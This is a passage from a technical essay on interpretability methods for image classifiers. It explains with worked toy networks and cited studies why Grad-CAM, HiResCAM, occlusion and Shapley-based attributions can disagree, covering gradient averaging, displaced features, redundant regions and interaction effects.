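*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used a stricter version of the grid test, which counts only pixels whose rank is guaranteed to survive small changes to the image. Most methods again localised well at the last layer. For the top 10% of pixels, Grad-CAM at that layer, occlusion and RISE all came close to perfect. RISE had done poorly in the tests by Rao and colleagues, which counted all positive values. Weak values scattered over the rest of the grid lower that kind of score but do not affect the top 10%.

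When two methods agree at the last layer, they identify the same grid positions as important, but their agreement doesn't show which pixels produced the features at those positions.

### Features that respond to pixels elsewhere

Laying an enlarged class activation map over an image assumes that each feature in the network's grid responds mainly to the pixels underneath it. If this assumption fails, the map can highlight pixels that do not affect the score, even when it correctly shows how much each grid position contributes.

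Suppose an image has two regions, with brightness 2 and 1. A filter's activation at each region is that region's brightness plus the brightness of the region on its left. The first region has no neighbour on its left, so the activations are 2 and 3. The network averages them to get a class score of 2.5.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the region | 2 | 1 |
| Class activation map | 2 | 3 |
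| Fall in score when the position's activation becomes zero | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fall in score when the region becomes black | 2 | 0.5 |

The map correctly ranks the right-hand position first, but most of the activation there comes from the left-hand region, so occlusion ranks the regions in the opposite order. If the filter used only the left-hand region, the map would be 0 on the left and 2 on the right, while the occlusion effects would be 1 and 0. The map would highlight only the region that has no effect on the score. HiResCAM would not help, because it gives the same map as Grad-CAM in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer.

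Enlarging the map can also hide regions that matter, as it does for the VGG network whose score does not depend on the bottom of the image. HiResCAM correctly gives zero to the lower nine rows of the grid, because the later layers do not use them. After enlargement, the map is blank from the 89th pixel row down, which is 61% of the image. But only 24% of the image is unable to affect the score. The rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, can affect it because the receptive fields of the upper grid rows extend that far down. Draelos and Carin's guarantee that HiResCAM highlights every location that raises the score therefore holds for grid positions but not for pixels.

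Distant pixels may have little influence even when the receptive field is wide. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined which pixels drive a given position in the last feature maps. They changed the image in up to 500 small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the activations at that position. The position is most sensitive to the pixels that changed most.

In a photograph of a bear, some positions in a ResNet-101's feature grid responded to a small area such as the head or an ear, while others responded to much of the body and the background. The mismatch between a position's location and the area it responded to was clearer in face-recognition networks. In the shallowest of three such networks, each position responded mostly to a fixed area nearby. In the two deeper ones, positions along the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face.

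This is good evidence that displacement occurs, but it does not show how common or how large it is, because Zhang and Günther present example images and do not report an average distance. Their procedure also combines all the channels at a position, including channels that hardly affect the class score. It finds the pixels most effective at reducing the activations, which may not be the pixels an occlusion test would rank highest.

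They also used the procedure to explain class scores, producing a pixel-level map. Removing the top 10% of pixels according to this map harmed the prediction more than removing the top 10% according to Grad-CAM (0.43 versus 0.27, where higher means more harm). At 50%, removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM did more harm (2.26 versus 2.17). Displacement may explain part of Grad-CAM's weaker result at 10%, but so may its coarse grid, which cannot select small details.

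Zhang and Günther leave vision transformers to future work, but the assumption behind enlargement has even less support there. Starting in the first layer, attention lets the token for each square of the image take in information from every other token, so each token's receptive field covers the whole image. Each token also passes its own earlier content forward, so it may still mostly represent its own square. This depends on the training, so anyone who overlays token values on the image should check it first. Occlusion doesn't need the assumption, because it changes the pixels directly.

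Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, combines the attention weights of successive layers, whereas Grad-CAM weights activations by gradients. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* warns that rollout maps and Grad-CAM maps are mathematically different objects. If a rollout map of a transformer differs from a Grad-CAM map of a convolutional network, the difference may come from the methods rather than the networks.

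### Whether ordinary networks have the same problem

Grad-CAM's averaging error requires only that the later layers treat positions differently, as they do in many ordinary networks. The figure of 22.7 may not be typical, though, because a network with most of its last feature maps cut off, or one that processes four photographs separately, is unlikely to be deployed.

Face recognition is a realistic case. Zhang and Günther tested networks without average pooling, so each position has its own weights. They compared Grad-CAM with a variant that, like HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position. They removed pixels from one of two photographs in the order given by each map, and measured how accurately the network could still judge whether both showed the same person. They also ran the test in reverse, adding pixels to an empty image. The table gives the average accuracy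 for the deepest network.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Position by position |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, removing pixels (lower is better) | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Sunglasses, adding pixels (higher is better) | 77.9% | 90.1% |
| Frontal faces, removing pixels (lower is better) | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| Frontal faces, adding pixels (higher is better) | 91.9% | 96.7% |

The variant did better on both tests in all 24 combinations of network and type of photograph. Its advantage disappeared on ImageNet photographs, where removing its top-ranked pixels did slightly less harm than removing Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM had nearly identical scores there, as expected in networks with average pooling and one linear layer. This contrast suggests that averaging, rather than another difference between the methods, caused most of Grad-CAM's weakness on faces.

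The defence is therefore correct for standard ResNets and similar networks, as long as the map explains the class score and comes from the last convolutional layer. If such a map disagrees with an occlusion test, averaging the gradients is not the reason. At earlier layers, a channel's gradients can vary from position to position even in a ResNet, so the defence no longer holds. Average pooling also does not protect against displaced features, and the displacement was more marked in deeper networks in Zhang and Günther's examples.

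Grad-CAM's defenders can also point to weight-randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. These checks replace a network's learned weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passes these checks, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that randomising the final layers of a network that identifies plant diseases made Grad-CAM's sharply localised maps almost uniform. The paper takes this as evidence that the localisation came from the learned weights and not from edges in the image.

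A map can depend on the learned weights and still assign them to the wrong positions. In the example with activations of 1 and 3, replacing the weights 1 and 0 with random values such as −2 and 0.4 changes the average weight from 0.5 to −0.8. The map is then blank after ReLU, so Grad-CAM passes the randomization check. If the two original weights swap places, the score rises from 1 to 3, and all of it comes from position 2 instead of position 1. The average weight is still 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map does not change.

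## Why occlusion can give little credit to evidence the network uses

An occlusion test gives a score of zero to any region that cannot affect the output, but it can also give a score near zero to a region that contributes much of the output. This happens when another region carries evidence that can substitute for it, as each eye of the toy cat does for the other.

### A region with a stand-in

Suppose an image has three regions and the last convolutional layer has two channels. Channel 1 responds to regions 1 and 2, and channel 2 responds to region 3. The network keeps only the highest activation in each channel, as the prostate-cancer network of Krebs and colleagues does. It then adds half of channel 2's maximum to channel 1's to get the class score. Both maxima are 1, so the score is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Assume that covering a region sets its activations to zero and changes nothing else,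 so the choice of fill doesn't matter.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in channel 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Activation in channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with the region covered | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion effect | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Occlusion ranks region 3 first. Covering it removes the only activation in channel 2, which lowers the score by the full 0.5. Covering region 1 lowers the score by only 0.1, because the maximum of channel 1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the value in region 2. Covering region 2 doesn't change the score, because region 1 still supplies the maximum.

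Grad-CAM ranks region 3 last. The gradient for channel 1 is 1 at region 1, where the maximum is, and 0 at the other two positions, so the channel weight, which is the average gradient, is 1/3. Multiplying the activations by this weight gives 0.333 for region 1 and 0.3 for region 2. The gradient for channel 2 is 0.5 at region 3 and 0 elsewhere, so the weight is 1/6 and region 3 gets 0.167. HiResCAM uses the gradients without averaging them and gives 1, 0 and 0.5 for regions 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the score.

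Grad-CAM's averaging explains only part of this disagreement. It is the only reason region 2 gets a positive value, but HiResCAM also ranks region 1 first, because that region supplies 1 of the 1.5 points. Occlusion gives region 1 a fifth of the value it gives region 3.

Covering regions 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 1.0, from 1.5 to 0.5. This drop is ten times the sum of their separate effects and twice the effect of covering region 3.

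*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a related case in which gradients fail too. An output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero for both inputs, because a small change leaves their sum well above 1. If the inputs were activations in a last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would give both zero credit, as occlusion does. The three methods would agree, but none would show which inputs produced the output.

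### Interaction effects

The separate occlusion effects of regions 1 and 2 fall 0.9 short of their joint effect because part of the score depends on the two regions jointly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, measure such joint amounts with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. Let v(T) be the output when only the regions in the set T are visible. The dividend of a set S is

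H(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of regions in S. For a single region, this is the output with that region alone minus the output with everything covered. For a pair, it is the output with both visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with everything covered. The dividend of a set of two or more regions is an interaction effect.

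In the example, the three regions have individual dividends of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Regions 1 and 2 together give a score of 1, so the pair's dividend, or interaction effect, is 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. The minus sign indicates redundancy. All other dividends are zero because the network adds the two channels. The dividends sum to the score, 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.5.

Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen attribution methods differ in how they share out these amounts. Occlusion gives each region its own effect plus the whole of every interaction effect it takes part in:

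E(i) = H({i}) + Σ_S H(S)

Here the sum runs over all sets of two or more regions that include region i. Region 1 gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, region 2 gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and region 3 gets 0.5, as in the table. The −0.9 counts toward both region 1 and region 2, so the three effects add up to 0.6 instead of 1.5.

The proof uses a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth network, so it doesn't cover a maximum, which is not smooth. The result still holds for a maximum because the output for any set of visible regions is the sum of the dividends of that set's subsets. Covering region i therefore removes exactly the dividends of the sets that include i.

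A second theorem shows that every pixel under a patch gets credit for the patch's whole effect, including interactions that don't involve that pixel. A patch large enough to cover regions 1 and 2 would give each of them 1 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.0 and move them ahead of region 3. Redundancy is therefore another reason patch size can change the ranking.

Grad-CAM leaves out interaction effects. According to Deng and colleagues, before the final ReLU it gives each activation only a first-order effect, the straight-line effect a gradient describes. It does so for a simplified model that treats the score as a weighted sum of the channel averages. In the example, that model accounts for 0.8 of the 1.5 points and does not include the −0.9.

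This theorem applies to activations, not pixels. If two groups of pixels interact in an earlier layer, the activations Grad-CAM starts from already include their joint effect, even in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer.

### Sharing the joint part

The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a region over every possible order, and it counts each interaction effect only once. Region 1 adds 1 if it is added before region 2 and 0.1 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.55. Region 2 adds 0.9 if it is added before region 1 and 0 if it is added after, so its value is 0.45. Region 3 always adds 0.5. The values add up to 1.5 and rank the regions in the same order as HiResCAM. Each interaction effect, or dividend, is split equally among the regions in the set, so regions 1 and 2 each lose 0.45.

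Occlusion gives too much total credit when the network needs two regions together. Suppose the network takes the smaller of the activations of regions 1 and 2 in channel 1 instead of the larger. The score is then 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Neither region adds anything alone, and together they add 0.9, so their interaction effect is +0.9. The table gives the values for regions 1, 2 and 3 in both versions.

| Method | Regions 1 and 2 are substitutes (score 1.5) | Both are required (score 1.4) |
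|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.55, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.9, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.333, 0.3, 0.167 | 0.333, 0.3, 0.167 |

Region 3 moves from first place to last under occlusion, although its own part of the score hasn't changed. The Grad-CAM map is the same in both versions because one position in channel 1 has a gradient of 1 each time, and the average gradient doesn't depend on which position it is. HiResCAM gives all the credit for the pair to the smaller activation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their own rules for sharing credit, where the result hides that both inputs matter.

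Larger groups inflate the total further. Deng and colleagues imagine a network that recognises study rooms, with 3 points for a book and 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book all appear. A room with all three scores 5. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9, because it counts the 2 shared points three times. They treat this repeated counting as a failure of faithfulness. The Shapley value meets all three of their principles. But the principle that occlusion fails requires the values to divide up the output, whereas an occlusion test measures how the output changes when each region is removed.

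Shapley values also require a lot of computation. An image with 49 regions has about 560 trillion combinations of visible regions, while covering each region once takes 50 runs, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of combinations. The values depend on the fill as well. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

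### Redundancy in trained networks

In *Transfer learning improves resting-state functional connectivity pattern analysis using convolutional neural networks*, Vakli, Deák-Meszlényi and colleagues (2018) trained models to tell young adults from elderly ones by the connections among 111 brain regions. For their occlusion test, they replaced one region's connections with zeros and classified 57 people again. Hiding one region lowered the accuracy of a model trained on public data by about 9 percentage points. Otherwise, the average change was −0.3 points. Accuracy fell more when they hid entire networks of related regions, by up to 12.3 points for a model trained on the researchers' own data and from 86.0% to 56.1% for the model trained on public data.

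Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would many small contributions that add up. Accuracy changes only when someone's predicted class changes, so small effects can leave it unchanged until enough of them accumulate. Vakli and colleagues suggest that the model may be insensitive to single regions because it was trained with dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training and makes the finished model less sensitive to missing inputs.

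Finding separate parts of one image that each suffice for the prediction is more direct evidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets, which keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence but fall below that level if any patch is removed. For 80% of the photographs, a VGG network needed 10 patches or fewer.

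They report an average of about two non-overlapping sets of patches per photograph, but their own breakdown implies an average of about 1.2, because 79% of the photographs had only one such set. It is safer to say that about 18% had two or more. The true share may be higher, since the search did not try every combination.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 5,000 photographs. They found more sets because they allowed sets to share patches. They also removed patches from each set and counted the subsets for which the network kept at least half of its original confidence.

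| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Patches per set | Subsets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 have few such subsets, so their confidence drops quickly when a set loses patches, but they can use another set instead. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour disjunctive because it resembles a logical OR between several combinations. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T lose confidence more gradually. Much of the difference came from the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a ConvNeXt variant reduced the number of subsets from 3,090 to 673. Jiang and colleagues think batch normalisation may let a few large activations dominate,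 which would make a network behave more like the one in the three-region example.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that every sufficient set overlaps every necessary set if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the image never undoes a prediction. Without this overlap, covering the necessary set would leave a sufficient set fully visible, which would preserve the prediction. In such a classifier, if an image has two sufficient sets with nothing in common, covering any one region leaves the predicted class unchanged, because no region belongs to both. Real networks are only roughly monotonic, and Jiang and colleagues show cases in which a few patches produced higher confidence than the whole photograph.

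The counts of sufficient sets are imperfect evidence of redundancy because they rely on the class probability. Suppose three regions each add 3 to a class's lead over its only rival. The probability is 0.9999 with all three visible, 0.998 with two, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with none. Each region alone is a minimal sufficient set, and covering any one of them lowers the probability by only about 0.002. Yet the class score is a plain sum with no interactions, and an occlusion test on the lead would credit each region with 3. The studies therefore show that the probability often stays high when evidence is removed, but they don't show that the score does.

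Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object to the 90% rule for a different reason. They require a set to make the class the network's top prediction, which meeting a confidence threshold doesn't guarantee. Their objection matters only when the network was unsure about the full image, since 90% of a high confidence still makes the class the top prediction. Their own rule accepts sets with low confidence. In a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", two sufficient sets included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23, while a third showed part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25.

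People hope a heatmap will reveal shortcuts like the shorts. Covering the shorts would probably not change the label, because the racket would still be visible. A set of pixels that is enough to produce the label can also be small. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) reports an average of 3% to 5% of the image, so the rest of the image could contain other such sets.

More recent studies also look for sufficient evidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt often have different sufficient regions in the same image. Such an image must contain more than one set of usable evidence, though each network may be able to use only one. *DD-CAM* (2026) builds a map from a minimal set of internal units that preserves the prediction when only those units are active. Because the set is minimal, the map can also omit redundant evidence. In the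 three-region example, it would keep regions 1 and 3 to preserve the full score and drop region 2.

### Telling redundant regions from unused ones

A near-zero effect can also mean that the network ignores the region. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests models that score a bird's visible features before predicting its species. In one model, covering the body part where a feature is found lowered that feature's score by 0.034, only 0.017 more than a random mask did. The paper concludes that the score barely depended on that part. In another model, covering the head lowered the scores by 0.755, while covering other parts lowered them by 0.135. The head often supplied the evidence for features elsewhere on the body.

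Redundancy could produce similar numbers if the network can use the head in place of a wing. Covering two regions at once helps distinguish between the explanations. In the three-region example, covering region 2 has an effect of 0 while region 1 is visible and 0.9 once region 1 is covered. Covering a region that the network ignores would have an effect of 0 in both cases.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends a similar test for the internal units of a language model, in which a feature is removed from all the units that carry it at once. Removing single units changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training spreads each feature over many units.

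It is hard to know which regions to cover together. An image with 49 regions has 1,176 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but pairs are not enough if three regions can replace one another, and there are 18,424 groups of three. A larger patch covers neighbouring regions together without extra tests, but it can't do the same for interchangeable regions on opposite sides of the image.

Chockler and colleagues rank pixels by degree of responsibility, a measure that accounts for the effect of covering regions together. A region's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group that includes the region, changes the prediction when covered, and needs every member to do so. Suppose the network predicts the class whenever the score exceeds 0.8. Covering regions 1 and 2 together lowers the score to 0.5, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Region 3 has a responsibility of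 0, because the score without it is still 1.0. With a cut-off of 1.2, region 3 has a responsibility of 1 and ranks first. The measure gives credit to regions that can substitute for each other, but its ranking depends on how close the prediction is to changing.

### Whether a near-zero effect is a mistake

The small effects in the three-region example are correct. The score falls by 0.1 without region 1 and stays the same without region 2. For someone who wants to know whether a sticker over region 2 would change the output, zero is the correct answer and Grad-CAM's 0.3 is misleading. On this view, readers are at fault if they treat an occlusion result as a measure of anything other than how the output changes when a region is covered.

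That reply justifies the numbers, but not the common conclusion that a low value means the network does not use the region. This conclusion is clearly false for region 1, because its activation goes straight into the score. Region 2 is less clear. The network computes its activation and then discards it in favour of a higher one, so whether the network uses region 2 depends partly on the definition of "use".

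Correct results for single regions also can't be combined to give the effect of removing several, since removing regions 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 1.0. A check for shortcuts can fail in the same way. Even if covering the tennis player's shorts changes nothing, the network may still call the picture a tennis racket when only the shorts are visible.

Class activation maps do not fill this gap. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly covered versions of a photograph a network would classify with more confidence. Students who saw a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3 correct answers out of 10, hardly better than guessing, and those who saw a map from a learned-mask method averaged 5.4. A third group, which saw several sufficient sets of patches and how the network's confidence fell as each set lost patches, averaged 8.6. This group had an advantage because its display included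 the results of covering combinations of patches, which a map with one value per region cannot show.

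## How far the two methods disagree in measured comparisons

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their standard of faithfulness when they introduced Grad-CAM in 2016. They expected a faithful map to give high values to the patches whose removal changes the class score, so they computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and the maps from each of five methods. The table gives the average correlations over 2,510 photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC 2007.

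| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation) | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (traces probabilities backwards from the class) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than existing methods, but their figures show only that its maps resembled occlusion maps slightly more than other methods' maps did. On a network with average pooling and one linear layer, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map before ReLU, so the gap between CAM's score of 0.208 and Grad-CAM's 0.254 probably comes from the modified network that CAM requires or from the finishing steps. The occlusion maps also depended on patch size. The team tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because those maps looked both sharp and smooth.

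### What a correlation of 0.25 means for the order of regions

Spearman's rank correlation, the usual kind, depends on how far each region moves between the two orders. With d for the difference between a region's two ranks and n for the number of regions, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The two orders below have a correlation of exactly 0.25.

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
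| Rank by occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank by Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Region C drops from third place to last, and the top region falls to fourth. The two methods agree on which region matters more in 12 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven regions, or 57%, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

A similar correlation can also occur when the two methods agree closely about the most important regions. Suppose an image has 100 regions, and both methods rank the same ten highest, in the same order, but rank the other 90 independently. The correlation would be about 0.27. Background often fills most of a photograph, and both methods give it values near zero, where the order is largely noise.

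People who look at the maps may find them more alike than the correlation suggests because a coloured overlay shows the bright areas but hides the order of the dim ones. Selvaraju and colleagues did so with the maps of one cat. *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, a current MathWorks software manual, also says that the two methods usually give qualitatively similar results. But it gives no measurement, and its example network, GoogLeNet, ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error there. In the manual's photograph of a dog, the occlusion map also marks the mouth and legs as evidence against "miniature poodle", which a Grad-CAM map could not show because ReLU removes negative values.

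An average over thousands of images can't show whether the two methods differed everywhere or only on the background, or how much their agreement varied from image to image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from different networks and found low to moderate correlations on average, but strong ones for some images and weak ones for others. It adds that the maps' smoothness may raise these correlations, because each value in the coarse grid spreads over a large area.

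### Both methods on one network

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) measured agreement between maps directly in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They trained 20 networks to diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye, and ran nine methods on each. They divided every image into seven regions, which were six sectors of the optic disc plus the background. For each map, they recorded what share of the pixels above 75% of the maximum fell in each region. The 148 test images gave 1,036 values per method and network.

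Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated poorly with each other and with the remaining methods. The highest correlations were between methods of the same type, mostly ones based on pixel gradients. To judge what counts as low, Sigut and colleagues compared each method's maps of a trained network with its maps of the same network given random weights. Those correlations were at most about 0.25, so the 0.254 in the Grad-CAM paper looks weak by this standard, though the two figures come from different images and different kinds of region.

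Two design choices limit what the glaucoma result can show. The networks have no average pooling, so Grad-CAM's averaging error may have lowered the agreement. The 75% threshold keeps only the peaks of each map, so a small shift across a sector boundary can change the ranking. Sigut and colleagues suggest that methods which compute different things may highlight different parts of an image without contradicting each other.

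In *Explainable GeoAI*, Hsu and Li (2023) applied occlusion and Grad-CAM to a VGG-16 that recognises eight types of terrain, such as craters and volcanoes. They counted how many of the resulting maps met each of several goals.

| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% |
| Marks several features of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% |
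| Follows the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% |
| Marks the important regions | 826 | 81% | 58% |

These percentages set a minimum for the disagreement. If Grad-CAM marked several objects in 71% of the images and occlusion did so in 30%, exactly one of the two methods succeeded in at least 41%. Hsu and Li explain that when a patch covers one volcano, another can keep the probability high, as in the three-region example. For sand dunes, Grad-CAM highlighted the surroundings instead of the dunes, which Hsu and Li attribute to discontinuous gradients. Averaging the gradients is another possible cause in a VGG-16.

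The goals describe what a person would expect a good map to show. The 81% for important regions therefore measures overlap with the labelled object and does not establish that occlusion was more faithful to the network.

More recently, Farvardin and Chapman compared maps by eye. In a photograph of a stork, occlusion appeared to mark only the head, while RISE, which uses random masks, marked the head and the upper leg. If the head alone is enough for the prediction, covering the leg would change little, so redundancy could explain this difference too.

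### Overlap with what experts mark

Several medical studies compare maps with experts' markings instead of with each other. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods this way. According to Sigut and colleagues, Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) still found a gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists. For 520 findings on chest X-rays, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's hit rate depended heavily on the type of finding. On X-rays from another hospital, the DenseNet's peak fell inside the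 outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are large targets.

A miss does not prove the map wrong, because the network may have relied on something the radiologists did not mark, or the features at the map's peak may respond to pixels elsewhere.

Sravani and Koppu (2026), in *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, assessed Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME on an ensemble of three networks that classifies skin lesions. Their trustworthiness score measures how much of a map's intensity falls inside the lesion, as outlined by software. They take the results as evidence that the predictions rest on the lesion and not on background artefacts. The score is useful for that check but cannot detect disagreement within the lesion. If Grad-CAM ranked the border above the centre and occlusion did the reverse, both could still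 get the top score.

Krebs and colleagues compared class activation maps for a prostate-cancer network with occlusion maps and pathologists' annotations. Maps from GradCAM++, a variant that weights positive gradients, resembled the occlusion maps more closely than maps from the original CAM did. They then gave an expert 87 tissue slides with CAM and HiResCAM maps and asked whether these could replace occlusion maps. The expert said both methods detected the patterns that indicate cancer, and CAM also detected non-cancerous tissue patterns. They had withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing the answer, so the review tested whether the CAM and HiResCAM maps made medical sense, not whether they ranked regions as occlusion did.

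A map's overlap with hand-drawn object outlines can improve without any change to the network. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) combined gradients from several layers and averaged them over areas with similar features to make the map cover whole objects. On PASCAL VOC training images, this overlap rose from 46.51% for the original CAM to 60.12%. That helps people who want to outline objects automatically, but the network's predictions depended no more on the newly highlighted areas than before.

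### Disagreement among other methods

Other explanation methods also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. 22 of them almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought that the raw values of different methods were not directly comparable.

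Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input. They did not test Grad-CAM or sliding-patch occlusion, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how much those two disagree. On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

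Much of the contrast may arise because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked segments of the image, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. KernelSHAP also works much like LIME, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they gave either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way to decide.

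Methods within the class activation family can also disagree. In networks that detect malaria in blood cells, Kanamugire and Djoumessi found coherent areas where Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed, often at the parasite or its edge. They marked differences more than one standard deviation above the average difference for that image, so even two nearly identical maps would have such areas. The location of the disagreement is therefore more informative than its extent.

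### The dispute over rank correlation

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation makes methods look more different than they are. In their example, two methods score how much each word in a film review contributed to a network classifying it as positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the two methods rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of word pairs ranked in the same order with the number ranked in opposite orders, is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

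Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which was consistently higher than Kendall's on their text classifiers. But higher values alone don't make it a better measure, because the two scales differ. For values with a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.44. On one dataset, two of the methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a Kendall correlation of 0.43, almost exactly the gap expected from the difference in scale. On a set of film reviews, the same methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 and a Kendall correlation of 0.28, compared with an expected Kendall correlation of about 0.41. Small differences in value may have lowered the rank correlation there, as Jukić and colleagues suspect.

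Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, since one very bright region can dominate it. Two maps could have a correlation of 0.99 even if one shows the network relying more on a hospital's marker than on the second lung and the other shows the reverse. Comparing the top few regions separately from the rest is safer for maps with a large background.

A trained network can have more than one correct importance ranking for the same decision. In the toy cat example from the first section, the ear ranks first by necessity and last by contribution, and both rankings correctly describe the network. Jukić and colleagues also assume that only one ranking is possible, so they treat disagreement between two methods as proof that at least one is unfaithful.

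### Deletion tests as a referee

If agreement cannot settle which map is better, a deletion test seems able to. It removes regions from the image, and a rapid fall in the output counts in a map's favour. An insertion test adds regions to a blank image instead, so a rapid rise counts as success.

The first step of a deletion test is an occlusion test. If both use the same regions, fill and output, no region can lower the output more than the one occlusion ranks first, so a class activation map can at best tie at that step. Occlusion may lose this advantage at later steps, because it measures each region while all the others are visible. The three-region network, in which regions 1 and 2 are near substitutes and the full score is 1.5, illustrates this.

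| Method | Order | Scores after removing one and two regions | Average | Scores after adding one and two regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3, 1, 2 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4, 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 |
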